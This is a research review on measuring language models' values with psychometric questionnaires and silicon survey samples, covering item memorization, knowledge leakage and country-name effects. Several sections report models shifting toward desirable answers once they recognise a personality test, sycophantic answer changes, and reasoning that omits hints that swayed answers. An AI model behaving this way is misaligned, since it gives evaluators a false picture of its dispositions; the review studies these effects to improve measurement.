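A model can do well at scoring the answer options without knowing the official key. If it gives more points for more agreement on every item of the BFI-44, it scores 28 items correctly and the 16 reverse-scored ones incorrectly. On the reverse-scored items, its errors on the five options are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points, or 2.4 on average. Its average error over the whole questionnaire would be 16 × 2.4 / 44 = 0.87, the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. Gemini made no errors on the PVQ-40 and the MFQ, which have no reverse-scored items. Its average error over all four questionnaires was 0.32, better than the typical model's 0.44. GPT-5's error of 0.01 does require handling the reversed items correctly, but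 the prompt names the trait, so a capable model can work out that being reserved counts against extraversion. The same reasoning is enough to reach a target score.

The best evidence of memorization is that GPT-5 can write out BFI-44 items from their numbers. The next best is its results at filling in missing words. The three scoring tasks mainly show that models understand the questionnaires.

### Answering to look good

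For a test of a model's own values, the model's understanding of what the items measure is as much of a problem as memory. A questionnaire only works if respondents describe themselves honestly, and a respondent who can tell which trait an item measures and which answer scores highest can produce any profile. GPT-5, for example, reached every target score it was given on the BFI-44.

However, it did so on request, which doesn't show that models steer their scores when nobody asks them to. They might, because developers train assistants to be helpful, polite and even-tempered. If a model connects an item with agreeableness, this training may lead it to choose the agreeable answer, regardless of how it behaves in other situations.

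Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found such a shift in models that are now old. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, with a new session for each batch so that the model could not see earlier questions. The more questions GPT-4 saw at once, the more desirable its answers became. When the batch size rose from one question to twenty, its trait scores moved by an average of 0.82 points on a five-point scale, or 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

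Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to recognition of the test. After five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five questions, even when it saw only one question, which suggests that the shift does not simply come from keeping answers consistent with one another. The shift also persisted when the questions were paraphrased, so it did not depend on memorized wording. Reversing all the items cut the shift roughly in half, so some of it may have come from a tendency to agree with whatever an item states.

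Newer models can still identify the answers that look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known trait profiles and rated the same 60 statements twice, once with instructions to be honest and once to make the best possible impression. Under the second instruction, scores shifted significantly toward the desirable end in all 45 comparisons (nine models and five traits).

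The researchers then arranged the statements in 30 pairs of about equal desirability and had the models judge which statement in each pair was more accurate. With this format, only 4 of the 45 comparisons shifted significantly. The pairs recovered the assigned profiles somewhat less well than the ratings did, perhaps because they yielded half as many answers. Here the models were playing other people and had been told to look good, so the experiment does not replicate the earlier one. But it shows that ordinary rating scales remain easy to manipulate and that a different format can make manipulation much harder.

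According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, models avoid reporting less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but express them when asked indirectly.

### Questionnaires and ordinary requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares eight open models' questionnaire answers with their responses to realistic requests, because people rarely ask a chatbot to rate its own agreeableness. The requests were 104 queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. For an earlier project, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and had filled in short value and personality questionnaires. Their answers showed which replies appeal to people who score high on benevolence, for instance. A model's benevolence score was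 the average log probability it assigned to those replies.

Two versions of the same questionnaire gave similar results for a model. The PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21 ranked the model's ten values with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the PVQ-40 ranking and the ranking based on replies was only 0.31. For the Big Five, the corresponding correlations were 0.77 and 0.26.

Song and colleagues attribute much of this gap to how obvious it is what questionnaire items measure. When they asked models whether an item measures a given trait or value, average F1 scores were 0.69 to 0.83 on the four questionnaires, but only 0.09 on the queries and replies.

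The researchers then rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and the PVQ-40 to make their subject less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when the others have nothing left to say. The trait behind an item explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers on the original BFI-44 and 24% on the rewritten version. For the PVQ-40 the drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance.

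A model that recognizes eight items as measures of extraversion can answer them all alike without having that trait, yet researchers have often taken such consistency as a sign of a stable personality. Training models to follow instructions appears to strengthen the effect of recognition. In four pairs of models from before and after such training, the value behind an item explained 42% of the variation in answers to the original PVQ-40 before training and 61% after. On the rewritten version, it explained about 45% both before and after.

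Rewriting an item makes it less familiar as well as less obvious, so the experiment can't fully separate recognition from memory. But when Salecha and colleagues changed the wording of items and kept the meaning, the shift toward desirable answers remained. This suggests that recognition is the larger problem, so a newly written questionnaire would not solve it if the purpose of its items were just as obvious.

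The comparison with ordinary requests also has a weakness, because a reply's log probability depends heavily on its length and phrasing, which could hide differences between values. Correcting for length did not close the gap between questionnaires and replies. But when Song and colleagues replaced the models' probabilities with people's ratings of the same replies, the values explained only 8% of the variation, against 2% expected by chance, so the models had only a faint pattern to reproduce. Even so, people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, and a useful questionnaire should do the same for models.

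The gap also appears when a model is asked to answer as a particular kind of person. Song and colleagues prompted models to answer as, for example, a man, someone over 80 or someone on the political left. The PVQ-40 answers shifted in much the same direction as the real differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. The average similarity was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For replies to ordinary requests, it was −0.03.

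A model's answers can be more consistent with one another than people's are. Libovický measured the correlations between answers to different World Values Survey questions. The Mistral setup whose average answers were closest to Americans' produced much stronger correlations than the American data. On his measure, the correlation patterns of human populations differ from one another by 0.64 to 0.95, while Mistral's differed from the American pattern by 1.62. A model can thus match a country's average values even when its answers correlate differently from those of the country's people.

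### Do the scores predict behavior?

This matters because questionnaire scores often fail to predict what a model does. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Han and colleagues who measured contamination) compared the self-reported traits of 12 models with their behavior in tasks from psychology. One task uses a card game to measure risk-taking. Another measures sycophancy by checking whether a model changes its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagrees. About 24% of the links between traits and behaviors were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction known from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had almost no effect on its sycophancy. Some large models did better, and the largest Qwen model matched the human direction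 82% of the time.

That may be too hard a test, because Big Five traits predict single behaviors poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, much the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific situations, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a risky card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. In the models, the correlation was 0.40 across three tasks when the questions and the task were part of the same conversation. Big Five scores still predicted almost nothing about the models' behavior.

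When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation vanished or turned negative for 9 of the 11 models. For sycophancy, it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' stated intentions were fairly stable between conversations, but their sycophantic behavior was not. The questions had apparently prompted the models to follow the policy they had just considered.

The correlation for honesty, meaning here how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, fell less, from 0.67 in the same conversation to 0.53 in separate ones. On a test of implicit bias, the correlation was strongly negative in both cases. A model tended to give more stereotyped answers under settings where it reported a stronger intention to avoid bias.

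The separate conversations are the more relevant test, since a user who asks for advice has not first given the model a questionnaire. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire items into statements about the advice a model gives, and then into 2,262 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which fits the statement. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. Yet in scenarios on which human judges were divided, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In another scenario, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and had not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten judges preferred waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking the trip.

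The prompt required the models to commit to one action, and with more freedom they might have given more cautious advice. That could explain some of the impulsive recommendations, but not why the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive, since every model had the same instruction.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with behavior in realistic tasks. The sexism task was to write reference letters for men and women, and the racism task was to recommend neighborhoods to otherwise identical Black and white users. Most models answered rephrased test items about as consistently as people did, so the scores did not depend much on memorized wording. But the scores did not predict behavior, and for sexism and racism, models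 with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, had a low sexism score but used many words such as "warm" in its letters for women, which earlier research has linked to worse hiring prospects.

With only 16 or 17 models, the size of these correlations is uncertain. A rank correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, and even the study's more encouraging result, a correlation of 0.47 between the sexism and racism tests, falls just short. Jung and colleagues also used only one task for each test, and a model that writes biased letters might be fair in other tasks. Their results are therefore better evidence that the scores fail to predict behavior than that they predict the opposite behavior.

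A questionnaire score shows which answers training has made more likely when the subject of a question is obvious, and this can help in comparing two versions of the same model. But it is poor evidence of the values that will shape the model's advice or letters. A developer who wants to know whether a model writes sexist reference letters should have it write several hundred and read them.

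## Do models use published findings when they answer as a person?

A survey respondent usually hasn't read what earlier surveys found. Psychologists call such people naive subjects and prefer them, because someone who knows the expected result may answer to fit it. A language model playing a respondent was probably trained on the results of every well-known survey. *It Knew Too Much* argues that the model's agreement with those results therefore can't be used to predict how it would answer a question nobody has asked.

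In the preprint on the World Values Survey's trust question, the models' answers correlated strongly with known survey results across language communities. The models also cited those results and the wider research literature without being directly prompted to. Subtle changes to the task could strengthen the correlation or nearly eliminate it.

The correlation alone doesn't show that the models recalled the survey. They could have guessed where the respondent lives from the language of the question, then answered with what they associate with people there. The citations are better evidence of recall, because a general belief about Norwegians doesn't include the name of a survey.

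The effect of small task changes is harder to interpret. A model that derived each answer from the respondent's circumstances should still show differences between communities after a slight change in the task. But people are sensitive to wording too, and Libovický describes an earlier study of World Values Survey questions in which the models' sensitivity to phrasing resembled human response biases.

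The changes also create a problem for researchers who tune a prompt by trying several versions and keeping the one that best reproduces a known result. If some versions lead the model to recall that result and others don't, this procedure selects for recall. The chosen prompt may then do worse on a new question than one of the rejected prompts.

### Is a reproduced result evidence of anything?

According to the preprint, reproducing known behavior provides "no evidence of generalizability to novel or out-of-sample behaviors". A hypothetical example can show when that is right. Suppose a model's answers match a published result, and that before seeing the match we considered it equally likely that the model recalls findings, simulates respondents or gives its default answer. The probability of each explanation is then the chance of a match under that explanation, divided by the sum of the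 three chances.

| Explanation (illustrative) | Chance of matching a famous result | Probability after the match | Chance of matching an obscure result | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls findings | 95% | 54% | 20% | 20% |
| Simulates respondents | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Gives its default answer | 10% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

If a model's answer matches a famous result, the probability of simulation rises only from 33% to 40%. The match nearly rules out the possibility that the model gave its default answer, but it raises the probability of recall more than that of simulation. If the answer matches an obscure result, the probability of simulation rises to 70%, because the model is unlikely to have memorized that result.

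So "no evidence" is a slight overstatement for a famous result like the one on trust, and a larger one for results that few texts mention. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized only 14 of the 180 published papers that Holtdirk and colleagues asked it about. A match with a result from one of the other papers would be more informative, though group association could still explain it if most people would expect that result.

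The preprint objects to using models as naive subjects. A model trained on published findings can still be useful for forecasting. An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes a study in which combined forecasts from models and people were more accurate than either alone.

### What a model's written reasons are worth

If a model playing a Norwegian writes that surveys find high trust in Norway and then picks "can be trusted", it seems to have relied on those findings, but it may have written that sentence to support an answer it would have given anyway.

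One way to test whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses this method to audit AI agents. In one case, the researchers forced an agent to start from a premise that denied human-caused global warming. Its final answer was still almost identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97, so the written steps didn't determine the answer in that case.

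A survey researcher could edit a cited figure in the same way. If the model has written that 60% of Norwegians trust most people, she could change the figure to 10%, let the model continue, and repeat this a hundred times. If far fewer of the answers are now "can be trusted", the written figure was affecting them. If the answers don't change, the written figure had no effect, but the model may still have used one it remembered. The agent in the global warming case apparently went back to what it had learned in training, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning.

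A model may have used a published study even if it doesn't mention one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints to the prompts, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model.

These rates determine how much silence is worth. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a recalled finding, the model mentions the finding in a share a of those cases, and it never mentions one that it didn't use. If an answer mentions no finding, the probability that it still depended on one is

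(1 − a) / (2 − a)

With Young's lowest rate, this comes to 38%, not much below the initial 50%. With his highest rate, it is 9%. The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. By a keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning they wrote before answering but in only 28.6% of the answers, so a researcher who saves only the final answers will miss most of the admissions.

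The rates are approximate even for hints. Young had earlier used three methods to classify acknowledgments in the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Models may report a remembered finding less often than a hint, because only the hint is in the prompt, where a model can point to it.

Many silicon samples also come from models that do not reason before answering. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), seven such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely mentioned a cue that had influenced their answers.

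Survey prompts can make the absence of published findings from a model's explanation even less informative. The prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an explanation "grounded in the profile" of the simulated person. A model that follows this instruction will justify its answer by the person's age or religion, even if the answer came from published findings.

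Detailed reasoning does not rule out recall either. *LogitTrace* (2025) includes a case in which a model received only a few keywords from a problem and still produced the right answer and a full worked solution. The model most likely remembered the answer and wrote the solution to fit it.

Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, instruct a model to give only the final answer to a mathematics problem, without any reasoning. They then repeat the test with a new version that has different numbers and wording but the same logic. A model that does much better on the originals has probably memorized them. The gap in accuracy between contaminated and clean questions widened as the researchers cut more of the reasoning.

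Survey questions have no right answers, so researchers can't measure such a gap on them, but they can still compare a familiar item with an unfamiliar copy.

### Real items and fabricated twins

In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to ratings. They had models play people who know little about, say, dietary supplements, and rate psyllium husk, a real plant fiber. The same simulated people also rated "Psyllyer humb", which does not exist. A person who has heard of neither should rate them about equally. If the real product gets higher ratings, the model's knowledge of it may have affected them. Lee and colleagues call this knowledge leakage.

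They began with obscure but real names from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations. Each had a documented record that was clearly favorable or clearly unfavorable, such as a known hazard. Before any model rated the items, one person classified the records using reference works, regulators' pages and news reports.

A language model from outside the tested families and a program that generates nonwords proposed fabricated twins for each name, 1,158 in all. The twins had to resemble the original in form and suggest the same kind of thing. The researchers compared the names' letters, length in tokens and predictability to a language model. They also searched for the exact phrases in Wikipedia, Wikidata and OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers.

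Finally, they asked the models they were going to test whether they recognized the twins, and discarded any twin that at least one model claimed to know. This removed 697 of the 1,158 twins (60%), which shows how unreliable a model's claim to recognize something can be. That left 88 favorable and 90 unfavorable items, each with a twin. Another 14 items were dropped because none of their twins remained.

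The researchers tested five models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Google's Gemini 3.5. They established a persona's ignorance of an item in three ways. In the first two, they asked either before or after the rating whether the person knew the item, and kept only the ratings where the answer was no. In the third, which they treated as the main version, they stated in the prompt that the person had never heard of the item.

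The measure is the average difference between a real item's rating and its twin's:

d = (1/n) × Σ (rating of real item − rating of its twin)

The researchers calculated it separately for favorable items (d_pos) and unfavorable ones (d_neg), because two kinds of leakage are possible. A name may do better simply because the model recognizes it as real. Call this effect f. Or the rating may follow what the model knows about the item, which adds an amount s when the record is good and subtracts it when the record is bad. Then d_pos = f + s and d_neg = f − s. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

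F = (d_pos + d_neg) / 2 = f

S = (d_pos − d_neg) / 2 = s

For household chemicals, personas who had supposedly never heard of the products rated how safe they were for use around the home. Favorable products scored 0.285 points above their twins and unfavorable ones 0.565 below:

F = (0.285 − 0.565) / 2 = −0.140

S = (0.285 + 0.565) / 2 = 0.425

S is the larger of the two, so the ratings mainly followed the products' safety records. The negative F would mean that being real made a product seem less safe, which is hard to believe. More likely, the assumption that good and bad records have equally strong effects is wrong, and a known hazard moves the rating more than a clean record does.

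### Denial in words, knowledge in ratings

In a separate check with 24 of the real items, Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of an item and then asked whether they knew it. Two of the models answered 96 of these questions each, and their personas denied knowing the item every time.

The ratings did not fit these denials. In the main experiment, with the same statement in the prompt, favorable real items scored 0.32 points above their twins on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap was positive for every model, from 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. It was also spread across products, with 72 of the 88 favorable items scoring above their twins. When the researchers relied on the persona's own denial instead, the gap was 0.39 or 0.47, depending on whether the question came before or after the rating.

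For unfavorable items the overall gap was only 0.08, which could be due to chance. But this average combines areas in which the gap ran in opposite directions:

| Area | Favorable items (d_pos) | Unfavorable items (d_neg) | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
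| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organizations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the questions explain the pattern. Asking how safe a chemical is leads directly to its documented hazard. For brands, the question was how likely the person was to buy from the company, and a real company with a bad record still scored higher than a name no company uses. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers grouped the areas only after seeing the overall result, and the areas differ in their items as well as their questions.

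A gap of 0.32 is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between favorable and unfavorable items when the persona was an expert who could use its knowledge. But differences between countries on value questions are often small too. On the portrait of someone who wants to be rich, Germany differs from the average of 29 countries by 0.40 on a six-point scale. A gap of 0.32 on a seven-point scale is equivalent to 0.27 on a six-point scale, about two thirds of the German difference.

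### How much of the gap is knowledge?

Lee and colleagues did not test any people, so we don't know how real respondents who had never heard of the items would rate them. Such respondents might well prefer psyllium husk to "Psyllyer humb", because "husk" is a familiar word that suggests grain. A simulated person who did the same would be realistic, and the gap between the two ratings would not be leakage.

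Their own data show that names alone strongly affect the ratings. Without any persona, the models rated the twins of favorable items 0.79 points above the twins of unfavorable ones, although none of the twins exist. The twins' names evidently kept part of what makes the original names sound good or bad. Subtracting a twin's rating from the real item's rating removes only the effect of that shared part. If the real name sounded better or worse than its twin, the remaining effect of the name would look like knowledge of the item's record.

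The screening may also have widened the gap. The researchers discarded every twin that a model claimed to recognize, so they may have kept the ones that sounded least like real products. The gap also appeared among the more plausible twins they kept, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Token lengths also matched less closely than the researchers intended, and with only one twin per item, a single odd name can distort a pair. Using several twins per item would reduce the effect of any one name.

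A proper human baseline would need two groups. People who don't know the items would show how much of the gap comes from the names. People who know the items but have to answer as if they didn't would show whether models are worse at this than humans. *The Average Patient* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for psychiatric questionnaires, between simulated patients and people told to feign an illness.

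An experiment with role-playing characters avoids the problem of names. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, put a secret into the prompt and stated that the character could not have learned it. For example, the character might overhear two mechanics say that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, but in Spanish, which the character doesn't speak. A twin scene had a different object and place. Zhang counted how often replies named the scene's own secret and subtracted how often they named the twin's, to cancel out lucky guesses.

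When 11 open models answered as characters, they used information from speech in a language the character didn't know at a rate 67 percentage points above guessing, and from speech the character couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above guessing. Most of the models could correctly state what the character could perceive, but still answered with information the character didn't have, as in the product ratings.

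Five of six leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely did this. Some of them, such as GPT-6 Sol, are newer than the models Lee and colleagues tested, and newer models might do better on the ratings too. But Zhang's test is easier to pass in one respect, because a model can more easily detect that it is about to name the mirror, and leave it out, than detect that a rating is a third of a point too high. In some models, the good results also depended on the format of the prompt. When Zhang changed the format, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points.

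Zhang could stop the leak by removing from the prompt whatever the character couldn't perceive, but someone running a silicon sample can't remove a published finding this way because it is stored in the model.

### Twins for value questions

A person may never have heard of a product such as psyllium husk, or of a particular organization, but every respondent can have a view on a value question such as whether most people can be trusted. Ordinary respondents don't know the published result, however. The twin of a value item should therefore be a new question about the same value, for which no result exists.

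For the portrait of someone who wants to be rich, a twin might describe someone who chooses jobs by what they pay. The researcher has the model answer both items as Germans and as people from the other countries. If the model shows a German difference of 0.38 on the old item, close to the published 0.40, but only 0.10 on the new one, that looks like finding recall, since group association and simulation should affect both items about equally.

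It would not be enough, however, because the new item differs in meaning and Germans may really differ less on it. The researcher would also need to ask people in the same countries the new item. If the difference in their answers was also 0.10, the model did well on both items. If it was 0.35, the model matched the published figure but missed the unpublished one. Repeating this with many pairs of items would show whether the model is generally more accurate on published ones. The most informative pairs would concern results that contradict a country's reputation, because recall and group association then predict opposite answers to the old item.

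The original design would need fewer changes for questions about confidence in organizations, which many value surveys include. But these questions mostly concern the police, parliament and other institutions that respondents know, so the persona can reasonably know about them too.

### Evidence from inside the model

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for signs of what information the model is using. The studies below used factual questions, reasoning problems and historical characters, not survey respondents, but their methods could be applied to surveys.

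Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. They used 800 true and 800 false statements to train a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Then they had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and applied the probe to claims that people of the time believed, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

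With prompting alone, the model answered in character every time the researchers asked for its name, era and occupation. But the probe's readings changed little. False claims that the character would have believed scored somewhat higher than other false claims on the same subjects, though they still registered as false. Further training on the character's answers also had a shallow effect. When the researchers challenged a model trained on them, it defended only 14% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 65% of the true ones.

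This suggests that a persona prompt leaves the model's stored facts in place, which fits the result that personas rated products as if they knew something about them. It does not show that a model uses those facts when it answers a survey. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to whether the model treats it as true. Most value questions also have no true answer to probe for.

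A more direct approach tries to separate recall from reasoning. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) compares a model's activations on questions that require reasoning with those on questions that require only a stored fact, such as the capital of the United States. If h(x) stands for the activations at the last token of a question x, the difference at a given layer is

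r = average of h(x) over reasoning questions − average of h(x) over recall questions

The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers can strengthen or weaken the activations' component along this direction while the model answers, to shift the balance between reasoning and recall.

For a survey, one could have a model answer the trust question as a Norwegian, state Norway's published trust figure, and answer a question with no published result as the same Norwegian. One could then compare where the model's activations lie along this direction in each case. If the activations for the trust answer were close to those for the published figure, but the activations for the unpublished question were not, that would suggest recall.

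The direction may not suit this purpose, though, because it separates solving a problem from looking up a fact, and imagining another person's opinion may be neither. A model's associations with a group might also register as recall, since they too are stored knowledge. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but asks whether it stays the same after further training. Until that is known, researchers would have to find the direction again for each model they study.

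Combining this method with fabricated twins would give stronger evidence than either alone. If weakening the recall component lowered the ratings of real items to those of their twins, but cautious and adventurous personas still gave different answers, the original gap in ratings would probably come from stored knowledge rather than from how the names sound.

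## What does a model draw on when told which country its respondent comes from?

Persona prompts for international surveys almost always name a country, and the name changes the model's answers. The name could lead the model to recall published survey results, draw on the country's reputation, or simulate the person's life. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, broke persona prompts into parts to find out how much of a silicon sample's accuracy comes from the country name and how much from the rest of the prompt.

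The real answers came from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries. Wang picked 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, health and happiness, and drew 685 respondents from each country. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every question as each of these people, given up to 20 facts about the person, such as age, education, income and political leaning. For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers within each country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. When Wang split the real respondents into two random halves, the halves' country averages typically correlated at 0.98, so the real averages contained very little noise.

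### Adding and removing the country name

| Description given to Qwen | Median correlation across the 42 questions |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
| Full profile without country and region | 0.34 |

The country name alone did as well as any longer description. Wang also added and removed the other details in blocks. Adding political views to gender, age and country lowered the correlations, and so did adding education, work and income. Household income accounted for most of the second drop, and it even made the answers about income less accurate. Since these details changed Qwen's answers, it evidently used them, but in a way that made its country averages worse.

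Personal details added just as little in a study of Americans alone. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two small open models 31 World Values Survey questions, once with eight facts about a real respondent and once with no description. Llama 2 13B matched the respondent's actual answer 36.6% of the time with the facts and 37.0% without them, while Qwen3 4B did so 39.8% and 39.1% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 27.3%. The researchers write in their abstract that personas often make performance significantly worse, but neither model's overall difference was statistically significant. Significant differences appeared only in a few subgroups, one of which had four members. Since neither prompt named a country, the models' default answers were apparently about as good a guess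 at American opinion as their answers with a persona.

In the last row of Wang's table, a full profile without the country still reached 0.34, far above the −0.03 for gender and age. Simulation could explain this, because populations differ in education and work, and a model that simulates people well should turn those differences into different national averages. But the profiles also contain clues to the country. Wang trained a simple classifier to guess the country from profiles that didn't name it, and it was right 28.7% of the time, against 3.3% for always guessing the same country. The most useful clues were the survey's standard phrases for education, marital status and main activity, and Qwen may have used them too.

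Wang tested whether the model responds to the particular country named by giving every respondent a wrong country and leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. On the 29 questions where a higher number means more of what the question asks about, the median correlation with the respondents' own countries was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with the wrong name. The drop from 0.40 to 0.34 is small and only just statistically significant, but it shows that giving a wrong name is worse than giving none.

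If the model had relied on the name alone, its answers should have matched the wrongly named country about as well as they match the right one under a true name. They didn't. They correlated with the named country's real averages about as strongly as with the respondents' own (the difference was 0.012, well within chance). The averages of the named and the true countries were themselves almost uncorrelated, so the shares of variation they explain roughly add up:

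0.34² + 0.35² ≈ 0.24

This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.49, not far below the 0.56 for the true name. The calculation is rough, because it treats medians over many questions as if they came from one. Still, it suggests that the answers blended the two countries about equally. The answers partly reflected the respondents' own country despite the wrong label, either because the respondents' circumstances shaped them or because the profile's wording revealed where the respondents lived. A cleaner test would describe the same circumstances in words that don't identify the country.

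### Countries ranked backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen put the countries in roughly the reverse of their real order. The reversal was strongest on the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82. Taken at face value, this means the model ranked the most accepting countries as the least accepting, and vice versa.

A more ordinary explanation is the answer scale. On this question, 1 stands for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement. Human respondents see a card that explains the numbers, but Wang's prompt for most questions gave only the range, such as "Scale: 1-5". Suppose the correct number for a country's opinion is x, but the model takes 5 to mean strong agreement. It will then answer 6 − x, and if y is the real average,

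correlation(6 − x, y) = −correlation(x, y)

A model with a good idea of which countries are more accepting would get −0.82 instead of 0.82. Ten of the 11 backwards questions had a scale that ran against the question in this way, and only three other questions in the survey did.

Wang tested the explanation on 22 questions by naming the two ends of the scale in words. When the scale had only numbers, adding the country name improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on those with a reversed scale. With the ends named, adding the country name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in Wang's main comparison. Llama showed the same pattern. For Qwen with full profiles, the median correlation over the 22 questions was 0.32 in a run with numbers alone and 0.65 with the ends named.

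A model can therefore fail to match a survey because of the answer format rather than a lack of knowledge. On the reversed questions, more knowledge about a country lowered the score. Anyone who had tested Qwen only with bare numbers would have concluded that it had learned nothing about European attitudes to homosexuality, or had learned them backwards.

Pooling the questions would have hidden the problem. Across all countries and questions, Qwen's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.82, mainly because some scales run to 10 and others only to 4 or 5. A model that always picks a number near the middle of the scale would do well on that measure without any information about the countries.

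The format also weakens one of Wang's suggestions. Qwen ranked countries best on trust in institutions, such as the police and parliament, and put them in the wrong order on health, household income and safety after dark. Wang takes this as a sign that the model knows what people say publicly about a country but not what residents report about themselves. That may be so, but the three questions the model got wrong all have reversed scales, so the errors would count as evidence only if the model still made them with the ends of the scales named.

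### The average of the neighbors

Wang also predicted each country's answers without a language model, by averaging the real answers of the other countries in its region. These averages did about as well on ranking as the best prompts, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.52 for the country name alone. That gap of 0.03 means little, because two identical runs of the model typically differed by 0.06. Adding national income to the regional information raised the correlation to 0.62.

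The neighbor average estimated levels much more accurately than Qwen with full profiles. Its typical error was 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for Qwen, or about half a point compared with almost two on a scale from 0 to 10. It was closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Qwen's estimates were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria, and its country averages varied only about a quarter as much as the real ones.

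This comparison is an unfair test of what the model knows, because the neighbor average uses real answers from the same survey round and the bare number scales hurt the model's performance. But it is the right comparison for a researcher who has surveyed 29 countries and wants an estimate for the thirtieth. That researcher would do better to average the neighbors' answers. Where nobody has surveyed the region, there is no such average, and a model's ranking might be a useful first guess.

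National averages on most of these questions change slowly, so a model that reproduced the figures from an earlier round would have come close to the new ones. Qwen's errors were three times as large as those of a crude regional average. So a model this small probably doesn't recall exact published figures when given the country name, or at least doesn't use them in its answer. It could still recall something vaguer, such as the fact that Finns trust their police, which it might have learned from a survey report or a travel article.

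### Survey results or national stereotypes?

Wang's experiments cannot separate these two sources, because replacing "Finland" with "Bulgaria" in the prompt changes both the survey results and the reputation that the model may have learned. Separating them requires questions on which a country's reputation and its survey results disagree.

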